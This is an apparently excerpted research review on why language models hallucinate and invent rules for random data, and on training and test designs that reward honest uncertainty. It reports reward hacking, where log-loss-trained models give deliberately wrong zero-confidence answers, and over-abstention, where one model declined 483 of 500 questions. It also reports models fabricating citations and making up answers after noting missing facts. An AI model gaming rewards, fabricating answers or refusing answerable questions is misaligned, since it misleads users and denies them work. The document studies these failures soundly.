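"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten well-known benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave partial credit, but could still score "I don't know" lower than an answer rated fair despite containing falsehoods. Developers use such scores to choose data, architectures and training methods, so the tests can influence a model even if it never trains on them.

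A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses four models from late 2025 to demonstrate the conflict. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions, first normally and then with a check that made it generate two answers and abstain if they disagreed. The score in the last column below subtracts a point for each error.

| Model | Accuracy, without and with the check | Score with an error penalty, without and with the check |
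|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 0.07 → 0.14 |

A developer would reject the check for every model if they looked only at accuracy, but adopt it for every model if they penalised errors. Incentives are only part of the problem, because the models were overconfident even when the prompt stated the marking scheme. With a stated penalty of 3 or 9 points per error and no check, all four models still guessed so often that they would have scored higher by never answering.

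Arithmetic shows that this kind of marking rewards guesses, but it is less certain that such marking caused the behaviour of today's models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) acknowledges that evaluations do not cause false answers directly. Changing the reward during training does change how often models abstain. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B rarely abstained at first, but did so on 55% of one set of trivia questions after training in which admitting uncertainty earned as much as a correct answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of the reward for abstaining controls the trade-off between accuracy and false answers.

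Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account altogether. They argue that a transformer always has to produce another token and can't tell when it lacks the facts, so only an external check can eliminate false answers. The point about tokens is unconvincing, because "I can't find a rule" is also a series of tokens, and training can make that answer more common. They are right that no reward can supply a fact the model lacks, such as someone's birthday. But a model explaining a series of numbers is given all the numbers and can check any rule against them.

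The incentive argument does not apply directly to noise, because "these numbers are random" can be a correct answer, whereas "I don't know" is an abstention. Suppose a model thinks there is a 70% chance that a series has no rule and a 10% chance that its own best rule is right. If the test includes random series and accepts "no rule" for them, then under right-or-wrong marking "no rule" has seven times the expected score of the model's best rule. If every series in the test has a rule, "no rule" always scores zero. The incentive therefore depends on which problems the model trains on.

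### Problems that always have a solution

Reasoning models learn largely from problems whose answers software can check, such as competition mathematics. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* that developers of reasoning datasets have focused on solvable problems and largely neglected unsolvable ones.

A common training method, called GRPO, shows how this could discourage a model from ever saying "no solution". The model attempts each problem several times, and the software compares the attempts with one another:

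advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in eight is correct, it has an advantage of about +2.6 and the other seven have about −0.4. On a solvable problem, any reply of "this has no solution" is among the incorrect attempts. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Training on solvable problems therefore makes "no solution" less likely whenever another attempt succeeds, and never makes it more likely.

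Adding very hard problems to training does not help a model learn to give up. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B failed all 64 attempts at about 7% of 2,000 competition problems, and that such problems contribute almost nothing to training. These problems have solutions, but even if they didn't, the model would get no more credit for giving up on them.

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tested the effect directly in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* by training four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. They then gave the models unsolvable problems, such as ones missing a necessary number. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered "I don't know" to 30% of one such set before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models ended up at 0% or 1%.

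They then repeated the training with a tenth of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. Three of the models now declined 79% to 85% of the same set, but the smallest model declined only 4%. Since the two training runs differed only in those problems, this shows that training only on solvable problems suppresses refusals in models of this kind.

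Comparisons of finished models link reasoning training to poorer abstention. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that reasoning models were worse at abstaining than the instruction-tuned models they came from, even in mathematics and science, where they had trained the most. Allowing one model to reason for longer improved its accuracy but not its abstention. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared seven reasoning models with their instruction-tuned versions and also attributed poorer abstention to reasoning training. The reasoning models spent at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

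Peng and colleagues found that their models could not learn to detect unsolvable problems without examples of them. Penalising false claims of unsolvability made the models stop refusing altogether when the training data contained only solvable problems. With unsolvable problems in the data, the same penalty improved their reasoning.

These models may have learned that a solution always exists, or only that saying otherwise is never rewarded. Song and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish the two. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, offer some evidence for the second. In one of their problems, a phone call costs 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, and the model has to give the price of a 36-minute call without being told the initial rate. Models often write in their reasoning that the rate is missing, then assume one and give an exact price. When Qwen3-4B explicitly identified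 a missing fact, it still made up an answer more than 40% of the time. A model that had learned that every problem has a solution would be less likely to write down what was missing.

Impossible mathematics problems also differ from noise because they contain a definite flaw to find, such as a missing number or a contradiction, whereas nobody can prove that a long series has no rule. In Peng and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 recognised 94% of impossible puzzles in which the player has to combine four numbers to make 24, but only 21% of competition problems with a hidden contradiction. The puzzle has a limited number of combinations to try. A random series is harder than either, because there is always another rule to test. The idea that training on solvable problems makes models invent rules for random data is therefore well motivated, but still a conjecture.

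### Perhaps the model is just following the prompt

A user who asks for "the rule" implies that there is one, and a helpful assistant may accept that assumption. In Ishikawa and colleagues' experiment, a prompt that let models call a series random eliminated most of the invented rules for four of the five models. Li and Gu found a similar effect on unanswerable questions when they added two sentences telling the model to answer if the question was answerable and abstain if it was not. Qwen3-4B's success rate on these questions rose from 47% to 75%, while its accuracy on answerable ones stayed at about 90%.

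The prompt therefore explains part of the behaviour, and more of it in larger models. The two sentences eliminated about 35% of the failures on unanswerable questions for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 52% for the 4-billion model and 59% for the 8-billion model. (A failure could also mean that the model never finished reasoning.) The remaining failures occurred even though the model had explicit permission to abstain. Similarly, Song and colleagues instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, and training on solvable problems still reduced such replies.

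Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asked twelve open models at different stages of training 900 questions about law, science and medicine, varied the prompt, and counted invented references. Averaged over the prompts, the rate was 4.8% for base models and 56.7% for post-trained ones. Asking for citations made post-trained models invent far more references but made the three base models invent fewer, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two effects. Asking for a longer answer instead had a smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the extra references.

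These results fit the incentive account, because someone who counts references without checking them would prefer the post-trained models' answers. But before collecting any data, Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would increase invented references most where the temptation was greatest, and the increase was not largest there. He concludes that the models may have learned to follow instructions, including an instruction to cite sources they don't have. To show that the reward is responsible, someone would need to change it during training.

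The prompt and the training can both explain why a model finds a pattern, since a base model has to learn to treat a request as something it must satisfy. To measure how much each contributes, researchers could give the same random series to every saved stage of an open model, with one prompt that asks for the rule and another that asks whether there is one. The base model would first need a few worked examples, some ending in "no rule", because without them it might continue the list of numbers.

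## Training a model to stop at the noise

If right-or-wrong marking encourages guessing, a developer can change the marking so that "this is chance" earns a good score. But a fall in false findings would not show that the model had become better at recognising noise. It may only be abstaining more often, and a model that declines every question reports no false patterns.

### Marks for the right confidence

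Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer together with its confidence, q, as a number from 0 to 1. The reward is

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared error is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. A model that calls heads on a fair coin with 50% confidence earns 0.75 if it is right and −0.25 if it is wrong, an average of 0.25. With full confidence it earns 1 or −1, which averages to 0. The table compares this reward with right-or-wrong marking and with a version that uses log loss (in natural logarithms) in place of the squared error.

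| Reply about a fair coin | Right or wrong | Minus squared error | Minus log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, 100% confident | 0.50 | 0 | unlimited loss |
| Heads, 75% confident | 0.50 | 0.19 | −0.34 |
| Heads, 50% confident | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| An impossible answer, 0% confident | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Right-or-wrong marking ignores the confidence, so a model trained on it has no reason to admit that the flip is a matter of chance. With the squared error, 50% is the best confidence to state. More generally, if an answer has probability p of being right and the model states exactly that, the average reward is

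p − p(1 − p) = p²

The expected score rises with p, so the model should also pick the answer most likely to be right. If the marking accepts "no rule" as an answer, a model that assigns "no rule" a 70% chance of being right and its own best rule 10% can earn 0.49 on average by answering "no rule", but only 0.01 by giving its own rule.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 factual questions, each with eight paragraphs, two of which were needed to answer properly. The researchers removed both of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and one of them from another third. They then tested the model on questions with all the evidence they needed and on six other sets of questions. The calibration error below is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, after grouping answers by confidence.

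| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions, with little loss of accuracy. Instructions alone did much less. When the researchers asked the model trained on right-or-wrong marking to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

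A model could be almost perfectly calibrated on these questions by giving every answer 62% confidence, but that would not show which answers were wrong. The AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.50 (no better than chance) to 0.69, and to 0.68 on the unfamiliar questions. The model had therefore learned something about when to be unsure, though its confidence remained a rough guide.

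The reward does not depend on why the model is unsure. A 50% forecast earns the same reward for a coin toss as for whether an unfamiliar village has a railway station, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. In one of their smaller experiments, the model saw up to five draws from a random source with five possible outcomes and unknown probabilities, then predicted the next draw. After training, it was right 34.4% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02. If every set of probabilities was equally likely, the best possible predictor would be right about 33% of the time, so the model probably had little left to learn. But every question in the experiment came from a random source, so the model never had to decide whether the draws followed a rule.

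Two later papers extend the method. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) aims to have the model reason about a whole distribution of answers, which suits a die roll better than a single answer with a single confidence.

### When a wrong answer pays

The last column of the coin table shows that log loss can reward a model for giving an impossible answer. Calling heads with 50% confidence scores −0.19 on average, while an impossible answer with 0% confidence scores 0. The impossible answer also scores better on average than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. In the five-outcome experiment, the instructions let the model answer −1 with zero confidence if it was really unsure. The model trained with log loss did this on nearly every question, which gave it perfect calibration and zero accuracy.

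Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, work out which rewards avoid this problem. The squared error is safe if it is weighted no more heavily than correctness. If it were weighted three times as heavily, guessing a coin flip with an honest 50% confidence would average −0.25, and a deliberately wrong answer would again score better. Tan and colleagues found that models trained with unsafe rewards on ordinary datasets sometimes gave deliberately wrong answers to selected questions. Unsafe rewards don't always have this effect, though. When Damani and colleagues used log loss on the factual questions, accuracy fell only to 59.5%.

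A model that exploits the reward in this way shows an extreme readiness to abstain. Its false-positive rate on random data and its detection rate on data with real patterns would both be zero.

### Learning from events that could have gone either way

A proper scoring rule also lets a model learn from real events whose outcomes nobody could have known in advance. Each event happens only once, but over many events the right probabilities still get the best average score.

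Training with GRPO can undo this because it divides each attempt's advantage by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and two attempts forecast 69% and 71%. With squared error, the higher forecast scores 0.012 better if the event happens, and the lower one scores 0.028 better if it does not. Weighted by their probabilities, these differences cancel, so the model stays near 70%. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences the same size. The higher forecast then gains 70% of the time and loses the same amount 30% of the time, so training keeps pushing the forecast up.

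*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found this effect in simulations. Standard GRPO pushed forecasts to the highest available probability when an event's chance was above one half, and to the lowest otherwise. Forecasts were well calibrated without the division, and also with two other common training methods. The same pattern appeared when Qwen3-4B learned to predict whether altering a gene would strongly affect cells, using results from real experiments. In the simulations, all the methods did equally well when the researchers scored only which side of 50% a forecast fell on, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the overconfidence. Damani and colleagues also left out the division, following work by Turtel and colleagues on training a model to predict real events.

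Training on outcomes can teach a model to state a base rate and stop, which is the right response to noise. But a model that lacks useful information will also learn to state the base rate. The gene experiment does not show how much of the remaining uncertainty came from chance and how much from facts about cells that the model had not learned.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Some versions of the American SAT deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest adding such penalties to existing tests of language models and stating them in each question. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, calling heads on a coin flip averages 0, the same as abstaining. With a penalty of 3 points, calling heads averages 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, and answering beats abstaining only above 75% confidence.

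Tan and colleagues prove that averaging this kind of marking over many thresholds gives a proper scoring rule. If the threshold t is drawn at random with density 2(1 − t), the average equals the confidence reward that Damani and colleagues used. A model learns less from a single threshold, because it gets the same reward for being 76% sure as for being 99% sure.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained Qwen3-14B with such penalties in four ways, with three random seeds for each. Before training, the model answered 79% of trivia questions and got 43% of those answers wrong. After training with the best method, it answered 28% and got 22% of those answers wrong. Abstaining at random would have left the error rate at 43%, so the model had learned to some extent which questions to skip. But its average score was only 0.009 above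 that of a model that never answers, and the differences between the four methods varied from seed to seed. On a second set of questions, every version scored worse than a model that never answers.

One possible reason is that the penalty often has no effect on training. If every attempt at a question gives an answer, a higher threshold lowers all their rewards by the same amount. Training compares the attempts with each other, so the change cancels out, and the model gets no signal about the penalty for an error unless at least one attempt abstains.

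Training a separate copy of the model to judge the answers worked better. Compared with a filter based on the original model's own confidence, this selector let through more trivia answers (31% instead of 20%), and a smaller share of them were wrong (14.5% instead of 23%). This suggests the selector was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because a filter that was only stricter would normally let through fewer answers. On the second set, the selector beat the filter but scored slightly lower than never answering would have.

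*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows that a high abstention rate can be misleading, because the models tested responded to the offer of abstention and hardly at all to the stakes. Moon gave factual questions to twelve versions of four open models. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. The final version of OLMo 3 7B declined 483 of 500 questions at the 50% threshold, although its answers would have been right 32% of the time.

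Moon then trained OLMo 3 to follow thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at an untrained threshold of 30%, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds did better, answering 64% of questions at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But both versions answered about 93% of questions at the 75% threshold when Moon added the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words". The training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored higher at an untrained threshold than it would have by never answering.

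Developers can also train models on questions that have no answer. Song and colleagues did this with unanswerable mathematics problems, and most of their models learned to decline them. But a model can learn to look for a missing number without learning anything about random data.

### Leaving noise out of pretraining

A developer could instead keep unpredictable tokens out of pretraining. Rho-1, a 2024 project by Zhenghao Lin and colleagues, is a well-known attempt to choose which tokens are worth learning. It first trains a reference model on high-quality text, then calculates for each token

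excess loss = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model

and trains only on the tokens with the highest excess loss.

If both models give heads a 50% chance on a fair coin flip, each has a loss of 1 bit, so the excess loss is zero and training skips the flip. If the model in training gave heads a 90% chance, each flip that landed tails would have an excess loss of 2.3 bits, so training could still correct the false pattern. But the filter also skips words that both models already predict well and facts that neither has learned, so an excess loss of zero doesn't show that something is noise.

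Rho-1 was designed to make learning more efficient. Its filter is part of the training software, and the finished model gets no information about which tokens the filter removed or why. The model may store less noise in its weights, but this kind of filtering doesn't directly teach it to recognise noise or decline to explain it.

### Fisher-R1: marks for a sound test

In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained data-analysis agents on datasets that sometimes contain no true effect. They built 8,642 tasks from simulated data, covering 27 statistical methods and subjects from server speeds to laptop batteries. Each task gives the agent a research question and a dataset but does not name the method. The true effect is zero, borderline or medium.

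For each task, a program ran the standard test on the simulated data and stored its p-value and decision as a hidden answer. The agents, based on Qwen2.5-Coder models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, first studied 3,851 worked analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers had discarded analyses that reached the wrong decision or a p-value too far from the hidden one. The agents then practised by reinforcement learning, making eight attempts at each task. They could inspect the data, run code in the statistical language R and read the output before reporting a p-value and a decision. A properly formatted attempt earned

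reward = 0.9 × exp(−|z − z*|) + 0.1 × (1 if the decision is right, otherwise 0)

Here z is the reported p-value converted to standard deviations on a bell curve, and z* is the hidden p-value converted the same way. Both are capped at 5. A p-value of 0.05, for example, becomes 1.96.

Suppose the hidden p-value is 0.50. An agent that reports 0.50 and concludes there is no effect earns a reward of 1. An agent that picks an unsuitable test, gets 0.04 and claims an effect earns about 0.23. The agent gets no reward for significance itself, so it has no incentive to search for a low p-value. The reward also puts little weight on the conventional 0.05 cut-off. If the hidden value is 0.06 and the agent reports 0.04, it makes the wrong decision but still earns 0.76.

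The hidden answer is the test's result, not the true effect. In about 5% of the null tasks, a valid test will be significant by chance, and the agent earns full marks for reporting a false finding. This is reasonable, since nobody could identify those cases from the data alone. The agent therefore learns to run a suitable test, which limits false positives to about 5%.

Miao and colleagues tested the agents on P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks based on real data from economics, biology and medicine. The hidden answers came from reruns of published or textbook analyses. To count in the last column, an answer must have the right decision and a p-value close to the hidden one.

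| Agent | Right decision, easy tasks | Right decision, hard tasks | Close p-value too, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, before training | 78.5% | 51.5% | 23.7% |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4% | 65.8% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 58.3% | 30.5% |

These gains carried over from simulated data to real data. In one cancer dataset, GPT-5.4 identified a few extreme values but still used a method sensitive to them, and reported a false association. Fisher-R1 used a rank-based test and found no significant association.

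Miao and colleagues report only overall accuracy, not separate rates for false positives and detection. If half the hidden answers were significant, 66% accuracy could mean that the agent found every effect but also claimed an effect in 68% of the tasks that had none, or that it made no false claims but missed 68% of the effects. No one knows which effects exist in the real datasets either. The training simulator could supply the missing figures, because it can generate new datasets with a known effect or with no effect.

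Much of the improvement also came from completing more usable analyses. After training, the 7B agent failed to complete a usable analysis on 36 tasks, down from 185, and chose the wrong method on 29, down from 50. The drop in wrong methods is closer to an improvement in statistical judgement, but it is much smaller.

Fisher-R1 learned to test one hypothesis that someone else had chosen. Neither its training nor P-Bench covers corrections for multiple tests. An agent with the same skills could still run hundreds of sound tests on the job programme that did nothing and highlight the best result.

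### Telling recognition from caution

A test of recognition has to measure false positives and detection together, on the same model and with the same instructions. Suppose a model reports a finding in 40% of null datasets and 70% of datasets with a weak effect. After training, its false-positive rate is 10%. What that means depends on how many weak effects it still detects:

| What training changed | False positives | Weak effects detected |
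|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 70% |
| The model withholds three quarters of its findings at random | 10% | 18% |
| The model demands stronger evidence but judges it no better | 10% | 31% |
| The model judges the evidence better | 10% | more than 31% |

The 31% assumes that the model's perceived strength of evidence follows a bell curve of the same width with and without an effect. A researcher can avoid this assumption by asking the untrained model for the probability of an effect in each dataset, then raising the cut-off until its false-positive rate matches the trained model's. If the trained model still detects more effects, it has become better at recognising noise. If both detect the same number, the developer could have done the same by changing the cut-off. Liu's 5% rule shows why this comparison is necessary, since it nearly eliminated false positives but also made some agents miss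 most of the effects they had previously detected.

The test data should look different from the training data. If the model was trained on treatment effects in tables, the researcher might test it on number series, coin flips and records of events over time. The researcher should pair each null dataset with one that has the same format, length and wording but contains a weak signal, so that the model can't pass by noticing which kinds of question usually have no answer.

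The signals also have to be hard to detect but strong enough for a good analyst to find. With 100 flips, a rule that calls a coin biased after at least 60 heads or 60 tails wrongly flags 5.7% of fair coins and detects 54% of coins that land heads 60% of the time. A model that matches those figures is doing about as well as it can, even though it misses nearly half of the biased coins. Including signals of several strengths would show where detection begins to fall.

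To check whether the model can also distinguish chance from ignorance, the researcher could reveal one outcome and ask for the probability that the next will match it. The researcher should then repeat the test with small changes in wording. A request for a short reply, which had no bearing on their knowledge, moved Moon's trained models from almost never answering to almost always answering.
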